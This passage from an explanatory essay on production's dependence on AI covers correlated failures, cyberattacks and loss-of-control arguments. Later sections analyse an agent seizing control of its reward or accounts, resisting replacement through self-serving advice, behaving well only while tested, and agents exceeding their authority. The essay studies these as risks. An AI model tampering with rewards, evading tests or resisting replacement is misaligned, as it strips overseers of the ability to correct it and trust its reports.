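The billion-dollar estimates look too high. If 18,040 farms with 40-foot planters had been affected, Illinois alone would have failed to sow about 1.5 million acres in four hours. All its farms sowed only about 1.1 million acres that whole week. Rain and the storm itself reduced that total, but hardly by enough to explain the difference. Assuming 6,014 farms and smaller planters gives about 380,000 acres, which is easier to believe.

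The yield penalty is also uncertain. Soon after the storm, Griffin's article for farmdoc daily used a yield loss of 10 percent, not 24 percent, for a three-week delay, based on Illinois planting trials. The 24 percent figure accounts for a crowded harvest as well as late sowing. With a 10 percent penalty, the table's highest figure would fall to about $700 million and the $565 million figure to about $235 million.

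Most importantly, the method assumes every affected farm stopped and waited. Farms that kept planting with markers lost much less, and farms with enough spare capacity to finish on the same day anyway lost nothing, so the total measures dependence only for farms whose best fallback was to wait.

A longer outage would have mattered more. In Miller's article, Griffin advised taking an early lunch, but said four-hour stops every other day throughout a spring would be serious. Losing precision equipment for a whole season could cut yields by 15 to 30 percent, though Miller considers a solar storm highly unlikely to disable it for that long. Experts told MPR News that there have been no widespread upgrades to prevent a repeat.

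### Harvests without industry

The storm cost some farms thousands of dollars but hardly affected the food supply. Even the larger estimates of the lost harvest average only a few bushels an acre across all American maize land. Unlike a single farm, a population can fall back on other farms' harvests, stored grain and imports. These fail only if a stoppage is very widespread or very long.

*The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) models such a case, in which the loss of electricity grids worldwide stops most industry. The cause could be, for example, an extreme solar storm, nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere or coordinated cyberattacks. Several of the researchers work for the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which studies how to feed people after a global catastrophe.

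The researchers divided the world's farmland into small cells. For each of four crops, they fitted a statistical model relating yield to nitrogen, pesticides, irrigation, machinery, climate and soil. They then reduced the inputs to what would remain after the catastrophe. In the first year, diesel stocks keep tractors running, but fertiliser and pesticide use falls by roughly 90 percent, and pumps that need electricity or fuel no longer work. Once the stocks run out, there are no tractors, artificial fertilisers or pesticides. Cattle pull the ploughs, and their manure is the only added nitrogen.

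| Crop | Yield loss in the first year | Yield loss once stocks run out |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37 percent | 48 percent |
| Maize | 30 percent | 48 percent |
| Rice | 32 percent | 35 percent |
| Soybeans | 15 percent | 42 percent |

Yields eventually fall by almost 48 percent in North America and Oceania and 44 percent in Europe and South America, but by about 26 percent in Africa, where many farmers already use few industrial inputs. The food available to people could fall by less than the harvest, because farmers now feed much of the maize and soy to animals, and the researchers assume that people would switch to a mostly vegan diet.

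These figures are rough, and several of the assumptions make them too optimistic. Moersdorf and colleagues had no suitable data on improved seed, which farmers might also lose, and they assume that some transport still works. The model also estimates the effect of losing tractors from places that farm without them today. Farmers there own draft animals and know how to work them, but a grain farmer in Iowa does not. Other errors could go either way. The model implies that rice yields rise by more than 10 percent without pesticides, which suggests that some of its estimates mix the effect of an input with other differences between regions.

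The study measures dependence on electricity, fuel and chemicals, not on AI. If every AI system stopped tomorrow, fertiliser would still exist and people could still drive most tractors. A loss of AI could approach the modelled losses only if fertiliser plants, pumps and tractors could no longer run without it and no one could restore manual or conventional control before the stocks ran out. The plant in Yokkaichi is far less dependent than that, because its operators can still switch back to the ordinary control system.

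## Failures that hit many producers at once

A single failure can stop many producers at once if they use the same model, supplier, signal or network. Such a shared failure can do far more damage than the same breakdowns would if they happened separately, even if each machine is as reliable as before. For example, a farm whose driverless tractors stop working can hire a contractor, but not if every other farm in the district needs him in the same week.

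### A thousand farms

Suppose each of 1,000 farms has a 2 percent chance each year of losing its driverless tractors in planting week. If the causes are unrelated, such as a broken sensor on one farm and a flooded shed on another, about 20 farms stop in an average year. The standard deviation, the usual measure of how much a number varies, is

√(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 4.4

In about two years out of three, between 16 and 24 farms will stop. Now suppose all 1,000 rely on one supplier, whose system has a 2 percent chance of failing that week. The average is still 20 farms a year, but on average no farms stop in 49 years out of 50, and every farm stops in the other year.

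Suppose local contractors keep enough spare machines for 50 of the 1,000 farms. That is more than twice what an average year requires if the farms' failures are unrelated. But if all the farms rely on one supplier, they need the spare machines only in the year that supplier fails, when all of them stop at once and the reserve covers just 5 percent. In the earlier example, a three-week stoppage cost a farm without manual tractors $70,000 if it could get a contractor and $240,000 if it had to wait. The table applies those losses to all 1,000 farms.

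| | Unrelated failures | One shared supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of farms stopped per year | 20 | 20 |
| Chance that more than 50 stop in a year | Under 1 in 100 million | 2 percent |
| Loss in a year with failures | About $1.4 million | $231.5 million |
| Average loss per year | $1.4 million | $4.6 million |

The average number of failures is the same, but the average loss more than triples because there aren't enough contractors for 1,000 farms.

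Real risks are usually partly independent and partly shared. If half of each farm's risk comes from its own equipment and half from the supplier, about ten farms stop in a normal year and all 1,000 stop once a century. Someone who kept careful records for 20 years would have an 82 percent chance of never seeing all the farms stop, and might reasonably conclude that a reserve for 50 farms was more than enough.

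### How producers come to fail together

A model can repeat the same error at every site that uses it. A weeding system that mistakes the seedlings of a new maize variety for weeds will do so on every farm that uses the system and sows the variety. Farmers often notice a problem by comparing their fields with a neighbour's, but if the neighbour uses the same model, the fields will look equally thin and the farmers may blame the seed.

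A supplier can also install a faulty software update on all its customers' machines overnight, whereas bearings wear out at different times on different tractors.

A lost signal can stop working machines, as happened during the 2024 solar storm. On 17 April 2023, a single communications satellite failed at 7.14 a.m. Australian eastern time. Long's *Inmarsat satellite failure* (2023) says this halted much of the cropping sector on Australia's east coast. ABC Rural's *Questions raised about reliance of satellite technology for farming* (2023) describes a smaller problem, in which some farmers lost guidance and went back to older methods of planting and spraying. According to Stock Journal's *Wake up call in GPS outage*, winter sowing was not yet fully under way, and a couple of days without the signal caused little trouble, though weeks might have.

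An attack on one supplier's equipment can hit companies that otherwise compete. In October 2026, attackers disrupted refrigeration in about 700 French supermarkets, where temperatures reached 50°C for about six hours, according to the Los Angeles Times' *French cybersecurity authority warns attack may be ongoing* (2026). The Intermarché chain reported losing tens of millions of euros in a day. The stores belonged to rival chains, but the attackers targeted control systems from one Danish manufacturer, Danfoss, according to a source in AFP's *French supermarkets suffer refrigerator shutdown after 'unprecedented' cyberattack* (2026). Danfoss told AFP that most of the affected equipment was old and no longer received security updates. Judging the safety of the food supply by the number of competing chains would have overestimated it, because those chains shared a supplier.

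Planning programs can cause a shared failure even when all of them work as designed. Suppose soybeans normally sell for 400 a tonne, and a forecast correctly predicts 440 if farmers sow the usual area. Each 1 percent increase in the total crop lowers the price by 1 percent of that forecast. If programs on a tenth of the farms respond by growing 50 percent more, the total crop rises by 5 percent and the price is 418, still above normal. If the programs on every farm do this, the crop rises by 50 percent and the price drops to 220.

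Farmers without computers can also act on a forecast without considering how other farms will respond to it. But they disagree about forecasts, so they are less likely to all make the same choice than a thousand farms running copies of one program. A designer can reduce the problem by having the program predict other farms' responses, though this is much harder than predicting how the weather will affect one field.

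### Tight coupling

How far a stoppage spreads depends on the slack between producers. The sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied accidents in industries such as nuclear power and chemicals, called a system tightly coupled if its steps follow each other quickly in a fixed order, with few stocks or substitutes to absorb a delay. A dairy is tightly coupled to its farms because cows need milking every day and the milk soon spoils, whereas a flour mill with a month's wheat in store is loosely coupled to the farms that grow it.

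The 1,000-farm calculation counts only the producers whose own machines fail. When producers are tightly coupled, the failure can also stop others whose machines still work. If the mill stops for a week, a bakery with ten days' flour carries on as usual, but one with a single day's flour loses six days of production.

Perrow thought the most dangerous systems were both complex and tightly coupled. He called a system complex if its parts affect each other in ways operators don't expect, and tight coupling leaves operators little time to work out what is happening. He argued that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in such systems, however careful the staff.

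Better planning can couple producers more tightly. Stock ties up money every month and pays off only when something goes wrong, so a program that minimises cost will reduce it unless someone has put a price on stoppages or set a minimum stock level. Each company that cuts its stock saves money, but its customers and suppliers lose some of their protection, and that loss doesn't appear in the company's accounts.

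### When everyone uses the same algorithm

Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The name comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a whole region's crop if every field holds the same variety. The usual worry is a sudden failure that hits everyone using the algorithm at once. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that a shared algorithm can also make decisions worse in ordinary times, even if it is more accurate than the people it replaces.

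Their model has two firms that each hire one person from the same pool of candidates, but an invented farming example shows how it works. Two farms each want to rent one of three fields, which would yield profits of 10, 1 and 0. A coin toss decides who chooses first. Each farmer ranks the fields correctly 70 percent of the time and in reverse order 30 percent of the time. A program reverses the order only 15 percent of the time, but it gives both farms the same ranking.

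| | Chance that nobody rents the best field | Average combined profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both farmers use their own judgement | 9 percent | 9.68 |
| One uses the program | 4.5 percent | 10.19 |
| Both use the program | 15 percent | 9.50 |

When the farmers judge separately, the best field stays empty only if both are wrong, which happens 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 percent, of the time. When both use the program, a single error by the program leaves the field empty.

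Each farm still gains by adopting the program. The first to adopt it raises its average profit from 4.84 to about 5.85, while the other's falls to about 4.35. The second farm can then raise its average profit to 4.75 by adopting the program too. Both then earn slightly less on average than before the program existed, and neither can gain by giving it up alone.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under two conditions, competition can lead two firms to adopt an algorithm that leaves them jointly worse off. However accurate human judgement is, there is some more accurate algorithm that has this effect. One condition is that when two independent rankings of equal accuracy disagree about the best candidate, the first choice on either list is still better on average than the second choice on that list. The other is that the firm that hires second does better when its competitor's ranking is less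 accurate.

The theorem does not imply a large loss, and in the example the loss is less than 2 percent. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates an upper limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. The effect also occurs only when producers compete for the same few things, such as land, workers or a contractor's time. If two factories use the same model to inspect their own products, neither takes anything from the other, and a more accurate model finds more defects. A single error that stops every producer remains the more serious danger to production.

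### Production stopped by attacks

A cyber attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) caused one of the costliest recent stoppages. In its *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2025), published on 2 September, JLR announced that it had shut down its own systems to limit the damage. Its factories built no vehicles that month, according to the BBC's *Jaguar Land Rover cyber attack caused UK car production to slump*. SMMT, the British motor industry's trade body, reported in *Cyber attack hits vehicle output* (2025) that national car production fell 27.1 percent that September.

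Manufacturing restarted in phases from 8 October, about five weeks after the shutdown, and JLR (2026) reports that production was back to normal by mid-November. The phased restart took about as long as the complete halt.

JLR (2025) recorded £196 million in costs related to the attack. Before those costs, it made a quarterly loss of £485 million, compared with a profit of £398 million a year earlier, though American tariffs and the end of older Jaguar models also contributed to the loss. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit, estimated that the attack cost the whole economy about £1.9 billion and harmed more than 5,000 other organisations, according to Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors*. CIR Magazine's *JLR cyber attack may cost UK economy £1.9bn* attributes the harm they suffered largely to the disruption of JLR's manufacturing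 and supply chains.

The £1.9 billion is an estimate, not a sum of audited losses, but JLR set up a £500 million scheme to pay qualifying suppliers earlier than usual, which supports the idea that suppliers suffered badly. A supplier that made seats for one JLR model could have had a full workforce and working machines but no buyer for its seats. This is tight coupling, as with the flour mill, but here the stoppage spread in the opposite direction, from the customer to its suppliers.

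The meat company JBS recovered much faster from an attack in 2021. It stopped slaughtering cattle at all its American plants for a day, and its American subsidiary paid a ransom of $11 million, according to Reuters' *JBS paid 11 million in response to ransomware attack* (2021). The company said it lost less than one day's worth of food production (Insurance Journal, 2021). Its unaffected backup servers probably helped, although the two attacks may have differed in other ways that matter more.

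United Natural Foods, an American distributor, had only partial fallbacks when a cyberattack hit it in June 2025. The company estimated that it would lose $350 million to $400 million in sales, though it expected insurance to cover much of the damage, according to SecurityWeek (2025). Modern Distribution Management's *UNFI Says Cyberattack Cost is up to $400M in Sales* lists about $20 million for extra labour, spoiled products and inefficient manual work. Insurance works well for one distributor, but an insurer that covered 1,000 farms with the same supplier would have to pay all of them in the same year if an attack shut that supplier down.

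All of these cases were attacks on ordinary computer systems, so they don't show how often AI would fail or behave badly. They are also a poor guide to how often attacks stop production, since companies seldom announce failed attacks. They do show that a factory can stop for weeks with its machines undamaged, because it also needs software to operate, order parts and ship products. If AI takes over scheduling and ordering, a factory could stop in the same way when the AI stops working.

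The cases also show that precautions against a failure can cause much of the stoppage. JLR shut down all its global systems, and JBS suspended every system it knew to be affected. In July 2026 the American milk producer Fairlife took some operations offline after an attack and suspended its US production, according to Associated Press' *Fairlife pauses US production after cyberattack breached milk brand’s systems* (2026). An owner who runs the same AI model in forty plants may face a similar choice. If the model makes a dangerous mistake in one plant, she may have to stop it in all forty until engineers know what went wrong, even if the other 39 have had no trouble.

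### Why farming may be exposed

Large farms are likely to adopt AI first and could bring very large areas of land under a few common systems. Many farms already grow one variety over a wide area. If the same algorithm also waters, fertilises and inspects all of it, a model error or a badly calibrated type of sensor could lead it to over-fertilise every field and damage the soil's microbes before the problem shows up in the harvest.

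The team deep_greens lost much of its harvest in the Dutch cucumber trial because of a connection fault, but the fault affected only one compartment. If a company had controlled a hundred commercial greenhouses through the same connection, all of them could have gone short of water at the same time.

Shared programming tools are a weaker reason for concern than shared services. Many developers build their models with the same free software, such as PyTorch or TensorFlow, which makes these tools a possible target for attackers. But a tractor that carries its own copy of a model keeps working if the tool's website goes down, whereas a tractor that has to confirm its subscription with a supplier's server every morning would stop if that server failed.

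Automated systems might also react to each other faster than people can step in, as trading programs have done in sudden stock-market crashes. This is more plausible for programs that buy grain or electricity than for those that manage crops. A mistaken sowing plan takes days to carry out, so a farmer has some chance to notice and stop it.

An AI model trained on little data about certain crops could give many farmers the same bad advice. Researchers have studied wheat, rice and maize far more than cassava or sorghum, on which many of the poorest farmers depend. If these farmers all followed the model's advice, their harvests could fail together. Subsistence farmers could then go hungry, because they eat what they grow and may lack the savings that could carry a richer farmer through a bad season.

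### What machines could make safer

People also cause failures, and AI could prevent some of them. A program can monitor a bearing's temperature all night without the lapses of attention that Bainbridge described in human operators. But fault detection works best against unrelated breakdowns. It might reduce the 20 scattered failures among the 1,000 farms to five without affecting the risk that the supplier's system stops every farm at once.

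A shared system also has advantages over human drivers. If one driver learns to avoid a soft patch by the river, the others don't learn it from him, but a supplier that finds a fault on one farm can correct it on every farm within days. The supplier can also do more testing than a single farmer could. As a rough guide, the supplier in the 1,000-farm example would have to reduce its yearly risk from 2 percent to about 0.6 percent, or one failure in 165 years, to match the average loss from unrelated failures.

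The strongest safety argument for automation is that it protects workers. For example, a driverless tractor can overturn without killing a driver. In Monash Lens' *What does the rise of AI in agriculture mean for the future*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who is critical of much agricultural AI, says that robots could free people from dangerous and miserable work, but he gives no injury rates. Driverless machines may also create new dangers for people who walk near them or climb in to clear a blockage, so a fair comparison has to include injuries to everyone on the farm.

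The trials in Yokkaichi, the cooling plants and the Dutch greenhouses measured things like steam, energy and profit, not injuries. Their reliability records are encouraging but short. Even a year without a failure would prove little, because a system with a 2 percent yearly risk of failure would have none in 98 percent of years.

Evidence about serious injuries takes even longer to collect. Suppose drivers suffer one serious injury per million hours of work. A fleet of 500 driverless tractors, each working 1,000 hours a year, would have to go six years without a serious injury before its owners could be 95 percent confident that its injury rate was lower than the drivers' rate. If the supplier replaced the driving software during that time, some of those hours would have been recorded with software no longer in use.

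## Whether dependence could cost people control of production

A shared failure ends when someone finds and repairs the fault. Jaguar Land Rover's factories stopped production for about five weeks after the cyber attack, but there was little doubt that the company would run them again. Loss of control would mean that people could no longer correct or stop AI systems without losses they could not bear, and it could happen even while factories and farms were producing more than ever.

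*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that writers on the subject often don't explain what control is. It defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. People can therefore lose control without any machine gaining it. If a planning program becomes too complicated to change and its supplier goes bankrupt, the farmer using it loses some control and nobody gains it. People can also lose control at one level and keep it at another. A farmer who lets software decide which field to work tomorrow may still choose the crop, and she can sell the farm.

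The argument that dependence on AI could end in loss of control has four premises:

1. Competition makes firms hand production decisions to AI.
2. The objectives of these systems differ from what people need.
3. Once the systems supply basic needs, stopping them costs more than any one company or government will bear.
4. No institution coordinates a correction in time.

If each of the four premises has a 70 percent chance of being true, given that those before it are true, all four together have a 24 percent chance. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that evidence for one step in such a chain doesn't automatically support the rest. They also distinguish human extinction from permanent disempowerment, in which people survive, perhaps comfortably, but lose their influence over the future. The four premises alone don't imply extinction.

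### The production web

All four premises hold in a story that the AI researcher Andrew Critch tells in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Technology companies start selling a "management assistant" that analyses a firm's cash flows, workflows and messages to recommend more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can direct their staff without them, and firms that don't use it fall behind.

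The most automated firms in materials, construction, property and utilities begin to trade mainly with each other. New manufacturers use robots to build almost anything, and one firm develops software that improves the management assistant. Together they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside companies. Within a few years, most of the web's human workers have retired on generous terms.

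Goods become very cheap, so nobody can show a court that consumers have suffered harm. Regulators can't follow the transactions, and board members no longer know whether their companies serve people or merely appease them. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people rely on the web for their basic needs and can't stop it. It gradually uses up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people, unlike machines, need to survive.

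Critch tells several versions of the story. In one, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the automated firms, and stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. In a faster version, automated organisations build free houses and run robotic farms that feed much of humanity at no charge, which makes opposition hard to organise. Every version ends the same way because competition to produce drives them all. Critch concludes that correcting or shutting down a single company may not be enough, since others would take over its role.

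### How far competition pushes

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons to expect firms to hand decisions over to AI. A company can copy an AI system but not an experienced planner. Employers face taxes and safety rules for human labour, few of which apply to AI. Firms and workers also stop investing in skills they expect machines to take over, which helps bring about the change they expect.

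A reviewer of Critch's essay objected that its story assumes the economy always makes the most efficient change, when large companies can stay inefficient for years and customers may resist. The evidence so far supports the reviewer about the speed of change. Driverless tractors were sowing soybeans in 2020, but a driver is still cheaper on most American grain farms, and none of the AI systems tested in factories decided what to make next month. Producers may still face competitive pressure to automate, even if adoption is slow. A farm that cuts its costs can rent its neighbours' land, and farms that don't cut theirs may be gone after thirty years.

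The pressure to drop human review depends on what the review costs, and most of that cost may come from delay. For example, a plant that makes a profit of $2.5 million a year might employ two schedulers to check every plan the software produces. They cost $200,000, or 8 percent of the profit, which the owner might accept as insurance. If the plant also loses $1 million because it misses cheap electricity and urgent orders while waiting for their approval, the review costs another 40 percent, and a competitor that doesn't review its plans could undercut the plant.

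Competition should therefore push people out of fast decisions first. If a board takes an extra week to decide on a production line that will run for ten years, the delay is about a five-hundredth of the line's life. So people can keep making the investment decisions, which shape all the others, with little competitive disadvantage. They could still lose much of the choice in practice if the same software makes the forecasts, selects the options and calculates the returns, and nobody on the staff can redo the work.

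### Whether machines that serve their owners would be enough

A planning program depletes whatever its objective leaves out, such as groundwater, but people who can read the objective can correct it by adding a price for groundwater. In the production web, the companies' true objectives are "large and opaque networks of parameters", shaped by training on what used to be good business practice, so nobody can correct them this way.

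Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems do what their users want, raised a more basic objection in the discussion below the essay. He asked why any company would maximise production if its AI served its shareholders. He argued that such a company would, like those in the essay, automate everything, trade with other automated companies and produce as cheaply as it could, but it would give the proceeds to its owners, who could spend them on food and clean water. If water ran short, its AI would work as hard to secure water for people as it did to secure electricity for machines. An automated chief executive that served the board would also tell the board what was going wrong. In Christiano's view, the essay's scenario therefore requires AI systems that fail to do what their own owners want.

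Critch replied that a system can serve its owners more or less well. In his scenario, each company's board at first meets its automated chief executive regularly. The meetings slow the company down, so the board holds fewer of them and accepts decisions that suit it a little less well. Every board wishes the others would stop cutting back on meetings, but they reach no agreement. Christiano answered that if a system keeps its owner content from day to day while drifting away from what she wants, it is a central example of a system that doesn't serve her. The two agree that this would be a disaster but partly disagree about what to call it.

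They also disagree about how much a company would lose by continuing to look after people. Christiano thinks it would lose very little. He estimates that if one group of owners reinvests 95 percent of its income while everyone else reinvests 99 percent, the group's share of the economy will have fallen by about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to the fraction of income reinvested, the loss is closer to a third. Either way, the group would be thousands of times richer than at the start. Critch worries more about the early years, when everyone might copy the most ruthless firms because of a small lead.

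Christiano's objection is strong against the end of the story, because owners who could still direct their machines would be very unlikely to let the drinking water run out. It is less reassuring for people who own nothing, since a farm's AI can serve the landowner perfectly and do nothing for the picker it replaced. For this reason, Kulveit and colleagues argue that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough.

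Developers haven't fully achieved even that. AI agents exceeded their authority in several cases in 2026, and OpenAI describes work to make one model less likely to take unwanted actions without permission while pursuing a user's goal. The company found that its models remembered instructions less well in long runs, and that training them to remember kept the model within bounds for longer. Some of these failures may therefore be closer to forgetting, as with Luna's attendance policy in the San Francisco shop, than to a conflict of goals, and developers can make them rarer.

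### Agents that plan far ahead

The goals of one class of AI may normally conflict with people's. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) covers long-term planning agents that plan far better than people. Its main example is a reinforcement-learning agent whose objective is to maximise its reward. If people may at some point withhold the reward, the agent has a strong incentive to remove their control over it, provided it has the opportunity.

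Suppose a factory agent's reward is the daily profit reported by the accounting system. The agent can raise that figure by running the factory well. It could also alter the accounts, but then it would have to prevent people from correcting them.

A hypothetical calculation shows why an agent's planning horizon matters. The agent can earn a reward of 0 to 1 a day, and honest work earns 0.8. Seizing control of the accounts takes 30 days, during which the agent earns nothing. If it succeeds, it earns 1 a day for the rest of its horizon, and if it fails, people switch it off and it earns nothing more. A reward counts the same whenever it arrives.

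| Planning horizon | How long people would let it work | Chance of success above which seizing control pays |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 30 days | Never pays |
| One year | One year | 87 percent |
| Ten years | Ten years | 81 percent |
| Ten years | One year | 8 percent |

Over a year, honest work earns 292 and a successful seizure earns 335, so the agent would need to be 87 percent sure of success for an attempt to be worthwhile. In the last row, people intend to replace the agent after a year, but its planning horizon is ten years. Honest work still earns 292, while a successful seizure earns 3,620, so the agent needs only a chance of just over 8 percent. Replacing old software is good practice, but the prospect of replacement makes attempting a seizure far more attractive to an agent of this kind.

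A process controller that plans minutes ahead would gain nothing from such a scheme. But planning crop rotations and investments requires looking years ahead, so the ability that makes an agent useful for this work also gives it an incentive to pursue the scheme.

In a 2024 interview with the Center for AI Policy, Michael Cohen listed the assumptions behind an earlier version of the argument. The agent forms hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do, and gathers information when the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. It can't rule out that interfering with its reward signal would be worthwhile, and it loses little by experimenting with the signal. It must also have some way to succeed. Cohen was describing a class of agents, not predicting which ones developers would build. He thought the language models of the time were weak reinforcement learners whose strength came from imitating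 human text. That is less reassuring now that reinforcement learning has greatly improved coding and mathematical ability.

Much of the risk depends on what an agent pursues after training. An agent that developers rewarded for good harvests might pursue the reward itself, or it might pursue good harvests and have no use for false accounts of them. Cohen noted that many people would refuse to enter a machine that gave them any experience they liked, and said that nobody understands the brain well enough to explain why. He thinks a capable reinforcement learner would be much less likely to refuse. Sienicki and Sienicki are more cautious, and say that whether a system seeks resources or continued operation depends on its design and constraints. Even an agent that pursued good harvests might resist replacement if it predicted that its successor would grow less.

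Testing may not show whether a system would escape human control. CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from the research centre where Cohen was a fellow, raises the question of how to test for this without giving the system a chance to escape. A tester can offer a fake chance, but a capable agent may recognise the test and behave well until it is released. In the Center for AI Policy interview, Cohen said that even if hundreds of papers showed such tests working on the best agents of the day, the results would not apply to agents that recognise the tests.

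This makes the theory hard to refute, because passing a test never counts as evidence against it. Tests do help with current systems. OpenAI turned observed failures into new tests and reports that better results on them led to safer behaviour in real use. That evidence comes from the developer and doesn't address Cohen's point about more capable agents.

Cohen and colleagues propose that governments prohibit developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and strictly control the resources needed to build them. In the interview, Cohen suggested identifying such agents by a list of dangerous capabilities and estimates of the computing power and training they require. He would exempt systems that only imitate people, and relax the ban once scientists could verify that an agent was safe. He accepted that the ban would also cover some harmless systems.

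Deciding which systems to regulate would be difficult. *Position* (2025) argues for regulating AI agents by the sequences of actions they take on their own. It objects that limits on training miss agents whose ability comes from computation during use. Cohen's definition also covers any algorithm designed to prefer the plan that best serves a goal over a long horizon. A chemical company's ten-year investment model fits that description, though it only fills in numbers for a fixed list of decisions. The definition therefore relies on the words "sufficiently capable" to separate dangerous agents from harmless programs.

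Cohen has also designed an agent that would lack the incentive. It works with one person in a sealed room, and the reward period ends before the door opens, so nothing outside can affect its reward. He concedes that it couldn't interact quickly with the economy. A farmer could take a cropping plan out of the room and follow it, but somebody would have to score the plan before the harvest, which requires the same scarce judgement as checking any other long-term plan.

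### Electricity and other things people can't switch off

Stopping AI agents may be costly or impractical where it would cause large economic losses, according to *Governing AI Agents* (2025). A company that stops also bears the whole cost and receives little of the benefit. Suppose each of 100 companies runs an AI system that adds 0.01 percentage points to the yearly chance of a $10 trillion disaster, and stopping would cost each company $100 million a year. Each company that stopped would prevent an average loss of $1 billion a year. But if it would suffer only a thousandth of the damage itself, it would save just $1 million by stopping, so it carries on. The companies would have to act together to prevent the full average loss of $100 billion a year, at a total cost of $10 billion a year.

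People depend heavily on electricity but still control it, which is evidence against the argument that dependence leads to loss of control. Moersdorf and colleagues estimated that a lasting worldwide loss of electricity grids would eventually cut wheat and maize yields by almost half, so no government could switch its grid off for long. People keep control because they can correct the system without stopping it. They can close one power station, build another and change the price while the rest of the grid keeps running. High dependence leads to loss of control only if people also can't repair or replace the system piece by piece.

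Unlike a power station, a planning agent might try to avoid being replaced. It could recommend selling the last tractors with driver's cabs, or put off repairs to the old control system until next year, and give a sound financial reason each time. An ordinary cost-minimising program might make the same recommendations, because idle tractors cost money. But if keeping the tractors were cheaper, only an agent protecting its position would still advise selling them. An auditor could therefore look for advice that loses money and makes the agent harder to replace.

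People already depend on others with their own goals, such as the owner of the only pipeline into a country, or an army that could depose the government it serves. They manage this dependence with rival suppliers, contracts and punishment, though armies do sometimes seize power. Having rival suppliers could also limit dependence on AI, if a factory can switch systems without rebuilding its records and machines. Punishment is harder to apply to AI. *Governing AI Agents* points out that AI agents don't by default value money or freedom, so it is unclear how fines or prison would deter them. Developers could try to build in such values, but an agent that valued its freedom might resist being shut down. Courts can still punish the agent's owner, which works as long as the owner can control the agent.

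### Labour, ownership, law and demand

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people influence the economy and the state by voting, buying, boycotting and striking, and also because neither works without them. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the American economy, and labour has received about 60 percent of income for over a century. States have needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gave rulers a reason to provide schools and extend political rights. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens.

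The historical evidence for this theory is mixed. Serfs and enslaved people did much of the farm work in many societies but had very little political influence, so being needed isn't enough to give people influence. Pensioners in rich democracies have considerable influence although most of them no longer work, but they live in states that still need their children's labour. No country has yet had a whole population whose work nobody needed, so the theory remains untested in the most important case.

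Ownership could replace wages as a source of influence. If households owned shares in automated farms and factories, directly or through a public fund, they would receive the profits and still decide what to buy. Christiano envisions this arrangement, which requires widespread ownership and owners who can enforce their instructions. A shareholder would have little control over production, despite receiving income from it, if she voted on a report that she couldn't check and that was written by the system she was supposed to oversee.

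People can lose influence over production even as their incomes rise. Suppose household spending doubles from 70 to 140 while the economy grows from 100 to 1,000. People can buy twice as much, but their purchases now guide 14 percent of production instead of 70 percent. The rest might go into data centres, power plants and the machines that build them. Kulveit and colleagues call this loss of influence relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

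Consumer demand gives people only limited control over production. Shoppers can make farms grow more tomatoes and less cabbage, but they rarely see how a farm makes its decisions, and because everyone has to buy food, a boycott works only while another supplier exists.

Law is stronger, because a government can require inspections, forbid a practice or take a company's property. In the production web scenario, law fails partly because firms move to countries with looser rules. Farming is less exposed to that problem than software, because farmland can't move abroad. A government that wanted a person to approve every change in water use could inspect the wells and punish the landowner. It would still need officials who understood the systems well enough to know what to inspect, and cheap imports from less strict countries could put its farmers out of business.

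### Whether anyone would act in time

Other participants in the discussion of Critch's essay doubted that governments would stand by. One argued that the United States, its allies and China account for much of the world economy and have gone to war or regulated companies for far smaller reasons than human extinction. The same participant thought they were few enough to negotiate, and that their own AI advisers would warn them if those advisers were honest. Critch was less confident, and saw at least a 10 percent chance that rival cultures would keep giving up control over their technology until humanity died out this century. These are judgements from 2021, and neither side had data to settle the matter.

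The threat of extinction gives people an unusually clear reason to act, but a gradual loss of influence may look like prosperity for years. Kulveit and colleagues add that companies that profit from replacing people can use their wealth to shape policy and public opinion, weakening the institutions that would have to correct them. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this process.

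The longer a country waits to stop a group of AI systems, the more stopping them costs, because producers lose the means to work without them. Suppose stopping them would cost $10 billion this year, and the government would accept a cost of up to $100 billion. If the cost grows by 50 percent a year, as drivers retire and farms sell their tractors with cabs, the government has less than six years to act. If it grows by 20 percent a year, the government has more than twelve. A warning that takes eight years to become convincing would come in time only at the slower rate.

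Handing over decisions isn't enough to make the loss of control permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki note that people may keep the right to decide, alternatives to the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. An argument for permanent loss has to show how all three would disappear. It is most convincing about alternatives, since producers already sell old machines and let skills fade to save money. It is weakest on the right to decide, which governments and owners have little reason to give away completely.

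### AI's need for people

AI systems also depend on people to run power stations, make chips, lay cables and replace broken parts. An agent that got rid of these people would eventually lose its electricity. Even with uninterrupted power, a data centre that lost 10 percent of its remaining chips each year would have about 35 percent of them left after ten years.

This need limits what an agent could gain by seizing control. In the earlier calculation, a successful seizure brought years of full reward. If the agent had power and spare parts for only 90 days after shutting people out, it would receive a reward of at most 90, compared with 292 for a year of honest work. Seizing control would then be the worse choice even if it were certain to succeed.

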